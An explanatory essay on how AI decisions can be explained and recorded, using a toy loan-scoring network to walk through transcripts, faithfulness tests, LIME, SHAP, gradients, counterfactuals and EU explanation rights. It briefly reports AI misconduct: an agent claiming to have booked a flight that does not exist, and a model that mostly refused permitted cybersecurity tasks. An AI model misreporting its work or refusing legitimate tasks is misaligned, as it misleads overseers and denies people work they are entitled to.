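# Explaining AI decisions: what explanation methods show and what ledgers of model activity add

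## How a neural network reaches a decision, and what can be recorded

Explaining an AI decision means saying why a system produced this output rather than another. This is hard for neural networks, the programs behind most current AI, because developers do not write their rules. They train a network on examples until its outputs are good enough. Researchers have developed methods that try to recover reasons from a trained network. Others have proposed keeping a record of what an AI system does that nobody can alter unnoticed, so that at least the facts of a case are beyond dispute.

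Suppose a woman asks a bank for a loan. The bank has trained a neural network on past applications and its loan officers' decisions about them, and the network gives her application a refusal probability of 0.90. The bank refuses every application that scores above 0.50, so it refuses hers. She wants to know what the system did and why. So does an auditor, a person outside the development team whose job is to find out. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles her to a statement of the specific reasons for the refusal, according to *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), a guide by the law firm Debevoise.

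### From an application to a score

A neural network computes only with numbers, so the application has to become numbers first. Suppose there are three of them, each on a scale from 0 to 1: debt relative to income (0.8), late payments (0.5) and time in the current job (0.2). The network multiplies each input by a weight, a number that training has fixed, and adds up the products. It does this twice, with different weights:

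- A = 2.0 × 0.8 + 1.0 × 0.5 − 1.0 × 0.2 = 1.9
- B = −1.0 × 0.8 + 3.0 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8

If either sum had been negative, the network would have replaced it with zero. A and B are the network's internal states, or activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output while processing one case. The network multiplies them by a last set of weights and adds a constant that also comes from training: 1.2 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = 2.2. It then turns 2.2 into a probability with the sigmoid function, which MathWorks' *Neuron Model* describes as squashing any number into the range 0 to 1. Here, 1 / (1 + e^(−2.2)) = 0.90.

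Training sets these weights automatically. It starts with arbitrary values, compares the network's outputs with known answers, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. This works because a small change in a weight causes only a small change in the output, which LibreTexts' *Sigmoid neurons* calls the crucial fact that lets such a network learn.

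A written rule might refuse applicants whose debt exceeds 40% of income and who have paid late twice in the past year. Anyone who can read the code can tell a refused applicant which condition she failed and what would have to change. An auditor can also follow every multiplication in the toy network, but no multiplication is a reason for the decision. More debt raises A and lowers B. For this applicant, an extra 0.1 on the debt scale adds 0.15 to the final sum. For someone with the same debt and time in the job but no late payments, B is zero, and the same 0.1 adds 0.24. So even with two internal numbers, the question "how much did my debt count?" has no single answer that can be read from the weights, and nobody decided what B should stand for.

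Every step of a neural network's computation can be traced, but the trace doesn't show what the steps mean. Debevoise therefore goes too far in saying that neural networks defy step-by-step tracing, whereas ordinary algorithms have branches that a reviewer can inspect. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that covers AI research for lay readers, is more accurate. Whoever runs the computer can see the neurons (the units that compute numbers like A and B), the connections between them and which neurons activate. Researchers who looked for a one-to-one match between neurons and concepts didn't find one.

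A lender could avoid the problem by using only readable rules, sometimes without losing accuracy. In *Context-Adaptive Thresholding for Conditionally Representative Monitoring and Classification* (2026), a rule that compares an applicant's credit score with a cutoff based on the size of the loan predicted defaults as accurately as a neural network, which was right 71.5% of the time. But both used only those two inputs, which leaves a network few patterns to find. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026), most credit risk models estimate the probability that a borrower will default. The standard choice for accuracy is gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, while simpler logistic models remain the reference for regulators. But when the researchers compared 33 methods on 14 sets of loan data,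 the newest neural networks did best on average.

*Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that the digital bank Nubank already uses in credit decisions for over 100 million customers (the figures are the company's own). The network takes the raw list of a customer's transactions, split into tokens. A token is the unit that a language model reads or writes, usually a word or a piece of a word. Nubank adds special tokens for whether money came in or went out, which of 21 ranges the amount falls in, and the month, day and weekday. The network looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a list of 1,024 numbers. These lists then pass through 24 layers in sequence, and each layer updates every token's list with information from the tokens before it. Only the last token's list draws on the whole history, so a final stage combines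 that list with conventional facts such as credit-bureau scores and produces one number.

The larger version has about 330 million weights. It processes up to 2,048 tokens at a time, so a customer history of that length produces 2,048 × 1,024 × 24, or about 50 million, internal numbers, even counting only each layer's output. Nubank improved on its earlier gradient-boosted model by 1.25% on a standard measure of how well a model ranks defaulters above other customers. The company says this is three times the improvement that usually matters to the business. Other institutions are building similar systems. *CADENCE* (2026) describes one, PRAGMA, whose developers trained it on 24 billion banking events from 26 million people and adapted it to credit scoring, among other tasks.

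### Language models and agents

Nubank's network has the design of a language model but stops at a score. A language model goes on to write. From the text so far it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = e^(z(i)/T) / Σ e^(z(j)/T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and the operator sets the temperature, T. A program then samples one token, meaning that it draws the token at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Repeating these steps generates every answer one token at a time.

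When a model samples its verdict, a 0.90 probability of refusal means that the decision can change from run to run. Suppose the bank replaced its scoring network with a language model that has to write "refuse" or "approve". *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions* (2025) has already tested five language models on 8,400 financial reports, as an aid to human underwriters of small-business loans. If the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.90 at T = 1, then on average one run in ten approves the same woman on the same facts. The chance that ten runs all refuse her is 0.9^10, about 35%. At T = 0.5 the probability of "refuse" rises to 0.988, and as T approaches zero the model refuses her every time. The scoring network returns 0.90 on each run, so the bank always refuses her. Most variation between runs comes from the random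 draw, and some comes from differences in rounding between machines, although Debevoise treats it as a trait of neural networks in general. If a sampled verdict is a refusal, the draw is therefore part of the explanation the applicant should receive.

Many current models write reasoning before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these "reasoning systems", which developers train to work through a problem in explicit steps, and calls the resulting text a chain of thought. Each new token depends on the text before it, so the chain of thought can affect the answer, but it does not necessarily state what produced that answer.

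An agent is a language model inside a program that lets it act. In the agents studied by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, the model first receives a message describing its role and another stating the task. Its reply can contain hidden reasoning, visible commentary and a tool call, such as a command to run on a computer. The surrounding program, often called the scaffold, runs the command and returns the result as a new message. The model replies again, and the loop continues until the task ends or the budget runs out. The transcript is the log of this whole exchange, including the instructions, the written reasoning, the tool calls, their results and the final output. The institute collected 6,390 transcripts from nine models working on 71 cybersecurity tasks, and many ran to more than 10,000 words.

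### Four levels of record

How much the auditor can find out depends on what records were kept, which can range from a single line in a database to everything that went into the computation.

| Record | What it contains | What it answers directly |
|---|---|---|
| Decision record | Input, output and model version | What did the system output, for which input, and which version produced it? |
| Transcript | Instructions, written reasoning, tool calls, tool results and outputs | What did the model receive, write and do, and in what order? |
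| Internal states | The numbers computed between input and output | What did each part of the network compute in this case? |
| Rerun record | Weights, input, software and random seed | Does the same computation give the same output again, and what does it give if one thing changes? |

For the invented loan, the decision record holds the application, the network's score of 0.90 and the name of the model version. These are enough to determine whether the bank scored the right person's data and applied its own cutoff. The network writes no text while computing the score, so there is no transcript to add. For agents, the transcript is usually the main evidence, and commercial tools already collect much of it. OpenAI's *Tracing* documents a service, on by default for new sessions, that stores the inputs, outputs, duration and status of every step. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*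 (2026) also lists timestamps, token usage and error codes among the contents of a log.

Transcripts can overturn a conclusion that outputs alone would support. A pass rate doesn't distinguish between attempts where the model tried and failed and attempts where it never tried. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, the transcripts showed that in at least 30% of its attempts one model did little except repeat that it could not comply, so those failures were not evidence about its skill. Transcripts still have gaps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript from the outcome, since an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no booking. It can also be unclear what text the model had at a given step. In the institute's set-up, the scaffold passed earlier messages back to the model but dropped its earlier hidden reasoning,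 so someone reading the full log sees text that the model no longer had. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) adds that different parties may hold different parts of an agent's input, which makes the input harder to reconstruct.

The log may also be gone by the time anyone asks for it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) reports that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it had detected a violation of its usage policies. It had agreed with some approved customers to store nothing by default. If an applicant complains after three months, the bank's own files may be the only record left.

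No bank would store all of a model's internal states just in case customers complain, because they take up too much space. At two bytes a number, the 50 million numbers for one Nubank customer come to about 100 megabytes. If all 100 million customers had full histories, a single scoring run would generate 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes), and Nubank scores its customers every day. Researchers do sometimes store data on this scale. Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes to build *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a set of tools for examining the internal states of its Gemma 3 models.

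The rerun record is the most detailed of the four, and it can be far smaller than a store of internal states because anyone with the weights and the input can compute the states again. For Nubank's network, the record would consist of less than a gigabyte of transformer weights, kept once per version, and a modest file of inputs for each customer. The auditor could also raise the applicant's income, leave everything else alone and see whether the score moves, which no stored log allows.

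It is difficult to record everything needed to rerun a decision exactly. Ezell and colleagues want incident reports to state the exact model version, the temperature and the random seed, which is the starting value that determines a program's random draws. Investigators may also need access to the model itself in the same software environment. The record must also contain the input as it was when the decision was made. Banks amend transactions afterwards, and Braithwaite and colleagues describe how prepayments on buy-now-pay-later purchases at Nubank changed the timestamps of older records, so that historical data included information that wasn't available at the time. The bank now gives the model transactions as they existed on the date of the score. An agent's input also includes what it retrieves from outside sources, such as websites that may later change, so an exact rerun needs the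 recorded tool results.

With a complete rerun record, the auditor could reproduce the 0.90 and list every internal number behind it, but still couldn't tell the applicant why the network refused her. Can anyone explain a model's decision faithfully, so that the explanation holds up when someone changes the causes it names? And would it help to keep the record in a ledger, where entries are linked by short digital fingerprints called hashes so that nobody can alter them without detection?

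## What counts as an explanation, and when it is faithful

When the applicant asks why the bank refused her, she means why it refused her rather than approved her. The computer scientist Tim Miller calls explanations that answer such questions contrastive. He reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) and concluded that people ask only for contrastive explanations. *Explainable AI* (2017) gives the general form of the question as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil, the alternative the person expected. People often don't state the foil, so whoever answers may have to guess it.

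A contrastive question is usually easier to answer than a request for all the causes. The philosopher Peter Lipton, whose argument Miller takes up, pointed out that answering a contrastive question requires only the difference between two cases. An applicant given complete accounts of a refusal and an approval would still have to find that difference herself.

The answer also depends on the foil. Suppose two other people applied to the bank with the three-input network, and both got loans because they scored below the 0.50 cutoff. The last two rows of the table show what the network returns if only one of the refused woman's inputs changes.

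| Application | Debt | Late payments | Time in job | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refused woman | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.90 | Refused |
| An applicant with less debt | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.48 | Approved |
| An applicant with a longer job history | 0.8 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.48 | Approved |
| The woman without late payments | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.71 | Refused |
| The woman with debt of 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.83 | Refused |

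If we ask why the bank refused her and not the applicant with less debt, the answer is her debt and her late payments. If we ask why it refused her and not the applicant with the longer job history, the answer is her late payments and her short time in the job. Both answers are correct, although the network did the same arithmetic for her in each case.

These explanations are correct because changing the facts they cite changes the outcome. The philosopher James Woodward built an account of causation on this idea. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if an intervention on X would change Y while other factors stay fixed at some set of values. Clearing the woman's late payments lowers her score from 0.90 to 0.71, so they are a cause of the score, but she is still refused the loan. If her debt were 0.4, clearing them would lower the score from 0.83 to 0.48 and get her approved, so on Woodward's account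 they are a cause of the refusal too. A letter stating only that late payments raised her score would be true, but she might pay off her arrears and be refused again.

A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the input that would have led to a different outcome. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) warns that researchers often confuse counterfactual explanations with contrastive ones. The two are distinct when there are many possible outcomes, but the distinction is less clear when there are only two, such as approving or denying a loan. An agent usually has many options. Someone who asks why it deleted a file may want to know why it didn't ask first, or why it chose that file and not another. A change that would have led to some third action answers neither question.

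### Three questions that sound alike

"Why did the AI refuse her?" can be about the network, its training or the bank, and each question needs different evidence.

Asking why the network made a decision means asking why this input led to this output. The table answers that question for the three-input network, and anyone with the weights and the application can check the answer.

The question about training is why it produced a network that behaves this way. If the loan officers whose decisions the network learned from were harsh about late payments, that may be why one of the weights on late payments is as high as 3.0. The direct test is to change the training data, train again and compare the results, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. Looking up training examples that resemble the case takes less. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable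 Language Models*, build such a search into their own model, but they say it shows similarity and not causation. They also point out that two models with indistinguishable accuracy can support contradictory explanations of the same output. So an explanation of why the woman was refused applies to the model version that scored her, and the next version may refuse her for other reasons.

The third question is why the bank relied on the network at all. The bank chose a cutoff of 0.50. With the same network and a cutoff of 0.95, it would have approved her. Nothing inside the network explains why the bank chose that cutoff, or why it decided by the score alone, without a person looking at the file. To find out, an auditor would have to read the bank's policies and test reports and interview the people who signed them.

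Most technical work on explanation deals with the question about the network, and the tests below do too.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the bank tells the woman that it refused her because of her debt and her late payments. This explanation may be wrong about what the network did, even though it convinces her and would convince most loan officers. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. For example, a second program trained on explanations written by humans can learn what a good explanation sounds like, but nothing guarantees that its text describes the model faithfully. They worry most about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful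 explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

Asking people whether an explanation seems right therefore can't establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. A test also shouldn't reward an explanation for citing the evidence a human expert would cite, because a model can be wrong, or right for a bad reason, and then a faithful explanation will look odd to the expert.

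Measuring whether explanations help people make better decisions doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model only when the highlights looked sensible. Their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model had used.

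Demanding that an explanation be faithful in every case is also too strict. An explanation is simpler than the model it describes, so it leaves out information, and critics can always look for an input where the two diverge. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a perfectly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and call for measuring degrees of faithfulness, either for a particular model and task or for a group of similar inputs. That makes sense for an auditor, who has to explain only one applicant's refusal.

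### Agreement and validity

Madsen and colleagues turn the idea into two testable conditions and apply them to attributions, which assign a share of the output to each part of the input or model. An attribution is faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions and a stated tolerance, ξ.

Their first condition is agreement: the attribution must predict what happens when someone intervenes. The tester uses the attribution alone to calculate how much the model's raw score should change, then makes the change, reruns the model and compares:

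|observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ

The second condition, validity, requires that the model was trained to handle the altered cases the interventions create. Otherwise, the tester may learn little about the original case from the model's response.

The three-input network shows why the set of interventions matters. Near the woman's own values, each 0.1 on the late-payments scale adds 0.39 to the sum that the network turns into a probability. Suppose the bank offers that rate as its explanation. If late payments drop from 0.5 to 0.4, the explanation predicts that the sum will fall by 0.39, and it does. If they drop to zero, the explanation predicts a fall of 1.95, but the sum falls by only 1.32, because B reaches zero on the way and can't go lower. With a tolerance of 0.1, the explanation is faithful for small changes but not for a drop to zero, which is the change she is most likely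 to ask about. So if the bank claims that its explanation is faithful, it needs to say which changes the claim covers.

An explanation can meet both conditions and still describe a variable inaccurately. Madsen and colleagues give the example of an internal variable that its developers label "sports" but that also carries hidden information about gender. The attribution could perfectly predict the effect of changing that variable and still mislead a reader about what drove the output. They treat the accuracy of each variable's human description as a separate requirement.

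Their company, Guide Labs, has an interest in these definitions because it designed its language model, Steerling-8B, to satisfy them. They call the model inherently interpretable, but Jacovi and Goldberg advise treating any such label as a claim that still needs testing. The two conditions don't depend on the product, though, so an auditor can apply them to anyone's model.

### Removing the evidence

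An older pair of tests needs no numerical prediction from the explanation, only a list of the parts of the input that mattered. The tester deletes those parts and reruns the model, then deletes everything else and reruns it again. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, scores explanations with measures of this kind. Write p(x) for the probability that the model gives its original output on the full input x, and r for the parts that the explanation cites:

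- comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)
- sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

If the cited parts really produced the output, removing them should make the probability collapse, so comprehensiveness should be high. Keeping only those parts should leave the probability about where it was, so sufficiency should be close to zero. (Some researchers reverse the sign of sufficiency, so that higher is better.)

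Suppose the bank replaces its small network with one that uses 40 facts about each applicant. The new network also gives the woman a refusal probability of 0.90, and the bank again cites her debt and her late payments. An auditor deletes those two facts, and the probability drops only to 0.85. The auditor then restores them and deletes the other 38, and the probability drops to 0.40.

- comprehensiveness = 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05
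- sufficiency = 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50

The explanation fails both tests. The bank would still have refused the woman without the two facts, and would have approved her based on those facts alone. The scores would have been good, at 0.60 and 0.02, if the bank had cited facts that lowered the probability of refusal to 0.30 when removed and produced a probability of 0.88 on their own.

The low comprehensiveness score shows that her debt and late payments weren't necessary for the refusal, but the network may still have used them. Several of the other 38 facts may carry the same information. A credit-bureau score, for instance, already reflects late payments, so the network could lose one and still rely on the other. A better explanation would cite the whole group of overlapping facts, and the auditor could rerun the tests on that group.

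A more serious objection is that deletion creates inputs unlike any in the model's training data. A network has to receive some number for every input, so the auditor can't leave one out. If she writes zero for the woman's debt in the three-input network, she describes someone with no debt. If she writes zero for time in the job, she describes someone who started this week. The first change helps the applicant and the second hurts her, and neither means "unknown". With 38 of 40 facts blanked out, the form resembles nothing in the training data, and the 0.40 may mostly reflect the blanks. Madsen and colleagues argue that methods that replace words with zeros, random tokens or arbitrary masks fail on what they call validity, because the result reflects how the model extrapolates to strange inputs rather than what the words did in the original text.

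The weakness also makes the scores easy to inflate. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) adds a component that detects whether parts of an input have been removed, so that the system can respond differently in the tests. On one dataset, this raised the comprehensiveness of one explanation method from 0.13 to 0.61, while the model's score on its actual task stayed at 58.2. Even the score for evidence picked at random rose from 0.05 to 0.65. Good scores that a company reports for its own explanations are therefore weak evidence unless someone else has examined the model.

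Two methods can reduce the problem. An auditor can fill the deleted fields with values from real applicants, repeat this many times and average the results. This avoids blank forms but can still produce impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Alternatively, the developer can train the model with parts of the input hidden so that it learns to handle missing values. Madsen and colleagues did this by training Steerling-8B to fill in masked words. This second method doesn't help with a bank model already in use unless the bank trains it further.

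I would therefore not treat a bad score as a final verdict on the bank's explanation.

### What EU law requires

If the woman lives in the European Union, she has a legal right to an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If a bank is allowed to make such a decision because it is necessary for a contract or because she has consented, she can demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A bank can't avoid these rules by buying scores from elsewhere. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a guide by the Irish law firm Arthur Cox, says an earlier ruling established that a score counts as an automated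 decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract.

The Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) spells out what the information must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight in her score. The Austrian court that referred the case saw clear signs that the information she received was untrue, since it showed very good credit standing although the company had profiled her as unable to pay €10 a month.

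The Court held that she has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Merely handing over an algorithm or another complex formula, or a detailed description of every step, doesn't meet this standard, because none of these is concise and intelligible enough. A company can't excuse itself by saying that its system is too complicated. By this standard, the list of multiplications behind the woman's 0.90 would fail as an explanation, even though it is complete and correct.

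The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. This is close to the contrastive answer that Miller's review recommends. For the three-input network, the bank could write: "With no late payments and half the debt, we would have approved you." An auditor with the weights and the application could confirm this in a single run. The altered application also describes an ordinary applicant, so the test avoids the problem of inputs unlike those used in training. But the bank chooses which change to mention. It could just as truthfully write "With no late payments and a much longer job history", which would be less useful to someone who can pay off her debts this year but would need years to build that history.

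The words "actually applied" in effect require the explanation to be faithful, but the Court set no test for this. The applicant usually can't test it herself, because the bank may claim that its model is a trade secret. In that case the bank must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much she may see. The Court also ruled out national laws that, as a rule, deny access when a trade secret is at stake. So the authority or the court may have to check whether the explanation is faithful.

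Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. That person can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. This right covers part of the question of why the bank relied on the network, and it can apply even when a loan officer made the final decision.

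Article 86 appears to be in force already, but it may have little effect on lending before December 2027 because it depends on a classification that doesn't yet apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Act applies in general. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, leaves Article 86 unchanged. However, for a list of uses, it postpones the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and the main duties attached to them, to 2 December 2027. The law firm Cobalt notes that this list includes creditworthiness checks. Even then, the Act will cover a private bank's older system only if the bank significantly changes the system's design after that date. A bank that leaves its current network alone could stay outside Article 86 for years, although its applicants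 would keep their rights under the GDPR.

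## Explanations computed from inputs and outputs

An auditor can explain a decision without knowing what any number inside the network means. She changes the application, reruns the model and compares the outputs. From the results she can compute a feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed. She can also find a counterfactual, which is a different application that the bank would have approved.

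These methods can give different answers about the same decision even when every calculation is correct. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who has too much debt or has missed a payment. Because anyone can read this rule, it is easy to check what the methods do with it. The lender refuses an applicant who has both problems.

| Too much debt | Missed payment | Output (1 = refuse) |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0 |
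| Yes | No | 1 |
| No | Yes | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |

The simplest attribution method is leave-one-out, which removes one fact and measures how far the output falls. Without the debt, the lender would still refuse her for the missed payment, so the debt scores 1 − 1 = 0. The missed payment scores 0 for the same reason. The two facts together are the whole reason for the refusal, but each scores 0 because fixing it alone wouldn't get her the loan.

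### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed approximating a complicated model near a single case with a simple one that people can read. Their method, LIME, has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image.
2. Create many variants of the case by removing random combinations of parts.
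3. Run the model on each variant.
4. Give each variant a weight, so that variants closer to the original count more.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using only a limited number of parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

The fit minimises the weighted squared error

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = e^(−D(z)²/σ²)

Here f(z) is the original model's output on variant z, g(z) is the linear model's prediction, and D(z) is the variant's distance from the original case. The user chooses σ, which sets how quickly the weights fall with distance.

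This choice can determine the result. Suppose the auditor applies LIME to the two-reason refusal, runs each of the four combinations once and measures distance by the number of problems removed. With a very large σ, all four combinations count equally, and each problem gets a coefficient of 0.5. With σ = 1, the variant with both problems removed, which is the only one approved, has a weight of 0.02. LIME then fits the linear model almost entirely to refusals, and both coefficients drop to 0.06. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear model if the original model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing the result to the user.

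LIME can still find serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of the test messages right. For one message, the explanation listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words from message headers that have nothing to do with either topic. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A developer can confirm such a finding by removing the headers and testing again, so LIME's coefficients don't need to be exactly right.

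### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to models under the name SHAP. The auditor starts from a baseline and adds the applicant's facts one at a time. She credits each fact with the change in the model's output when she adds it, then averages these changes over every possible order.

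In the two-reason case, the baseline is an applicant with neither problem. If the debt is added first, it turns an approval into a refusal and gets a credit of 1, and the missed payment gets 0. If the missed payment is added first, the credits are reversed. Averaged over the two orders, each reason gets 0.5.

For any number of facts, the Shapley value of fact i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

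F is the set of all facts, and the sum runs over every subset S of F that leaves out i. f(S) is the output when only the facts in S are present, and |S| is the number of facts in S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the facts in which exactly the facts in S come before i. With two facts, the fraction is always 1/2.

Lundberg and Lee prove that this is the only attribution of its kind with three properties. The scores add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. A missing fact scores zero. And if the model changes so that a fact contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score doesn't fall.

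A bank that uses 40 facts would have to evaluate about a trillion combinations to compute Shapley values exactly. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of those combinations. It uses the same kind of weighted regression as LIME, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients are Shapley values. When facts are unknown, SHAP averages the model's outputs over their possible values. Computing that average usually involves assuming that the facts are independent, which again introduces impossible applicants.

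The choice of baseline also matters. The woman whom the three-input network refused can be compared with either of the two applicants it approved, one with less debt and one with a longer job history. The sum that the network turns into a probability is 2.2 for her and −0.08 for each of them, so with either applicant as the baseline, her Shapley values must add up to 2.28.

| Baseline | Debt | Late payments | Time in job |
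|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant with less debt | 0.78 | 1.50 | 0 |
| Applicant with a longer job history | 0 | 1.50 | 0.78 |
| Average over both applicants | 0.39 | 1.50 | 0.39 |

In the first row, raising the debt from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 0.96 to the sum if it comes before the late payments and 0.60 if it comes after them, for an average of 0.78. In the second row, debt scores zero because she and the other applicant owe the same relative to income. The rows answer different contrastive questions, so a bank that reports SHAP values without naming the baseline hasn't told her which question it answered.

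### Gradients and saliency maps

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. At the woman's values, the gradients of the network's sum are 1.5 for debt, 3.9 for late payments and −0.75 for time in the job. A program can compute all of them at once by working backwards through the network, but it needs the weights, which LIME and Kernel SHAP don't need.

Because a gradient describes only tiny changes, it can be zero for an input that matters. In the two-reason case, slightly less debt is still too much debt, so the gradient for debt is zero. Integrated gradients, the method introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), deals with some such cases by following a straight line from a baseline b to the actual input x. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies the average by the total change in that input:

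IG(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) × ∫ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂x(i) dα, with α running from 0 to 1

When the woman is compared with the approved applicant who has less debt, integrated gradients gives scores of 0.70 for debt and 1.58 for late payments. These also add up to 2.28, but they differ from the Shapley values of 0.78 and 1.50 because integrated gradients changes both facts together, while the Shapley calculation changes one at a time. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients, says that the method doesn't address interactions between inputs or the logic that the network uses.

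For images, gradient methods produce a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. A map that outlines the bird in a photo of a bird looks convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether such maps depend on what the network has learned. They took Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photos, and replaced its learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A faithful map should change as the learned weights are replaced.

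The maps from plain gradients changed when layers were randomized. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, stayed the same no matter how many layers were randomized. For integrated gradients, the correlation between the old and new scores, with signs included, fell to about zero almost immediately. But the bird's outline remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized, so someone judging by eye could have mistaken the map for an explanation of a working network.

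In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had recognised it. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained model, produces very similar pictures.

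The results depend partly on the test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation and ordinary backpropagation both passed these modified tests. When a picture contains one object, an outline of it and a faithful map can look much the same, so the original tests may make some methods seem worse than they are.

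Researchers still use the weight test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new image classifier, HiT, and found that its maps changed substantially when the weights were randomized. The paper takes this as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. This conclusion is too strong, because a map that turned the weights into meaningless speckles would also change. The test can give good reason to reject a map that fails it, but passing shows only that the map depends on the network somehow.

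Madsen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't encourage a language model to be nearly linear, so a gradient may be a poor guide to the effect of removing a whole word. Users may also have no way to check whether it is.

### Counterfactuals: the smallest change that reverses the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, suggested telling people what would have had to be different. Their example is an applicant with an income of £30,000 who learns that the lender would have offered her the loan at £45,000. To find such a statement, a program keeps the model fixed and searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

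λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The target output is y′, and d measures the distance between the altered input and the real one. The program increases λ until the output is close enough to the target.

In the two-reason case, the smallest change that reverses the refusal is to fix both problems. The methods therefore give the applicant these answers:

| Method | Debt | Missed payment | What the result means |
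|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | Fixing one problem alone changes nothing |
| Shapley values, baseline with neither problem | 0.5 | 0.5 | The two problems share the credit for the refusal equally |
| LIME, σ = 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 | A linear model fitted mostly to refusals is almost flat |
| Counterfactual | Must change | Must change | Fixing both problems would reverse the refusal |

Each of these answers is valid. The applicant needs the counterfactual if she wants to know how to get the loan. An auditor needs the leave-one-out score to find out whether the missed payment was necessary for the refusal.

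With numerical inputs, the "smallest" change depends on how the program measures distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score, then searched for the smallest changes that would give each student an average prediction. One student had an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. With ordinary squared distance, and race restricted to valid values, the search raised the grade average to 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at about 4. The researchers then divided the size of each change by how much that input typically varies among students and added up the results, which also favours changing few inputs. With this measure, the search kept the student's grades the same and raised the exam score to 34.9.

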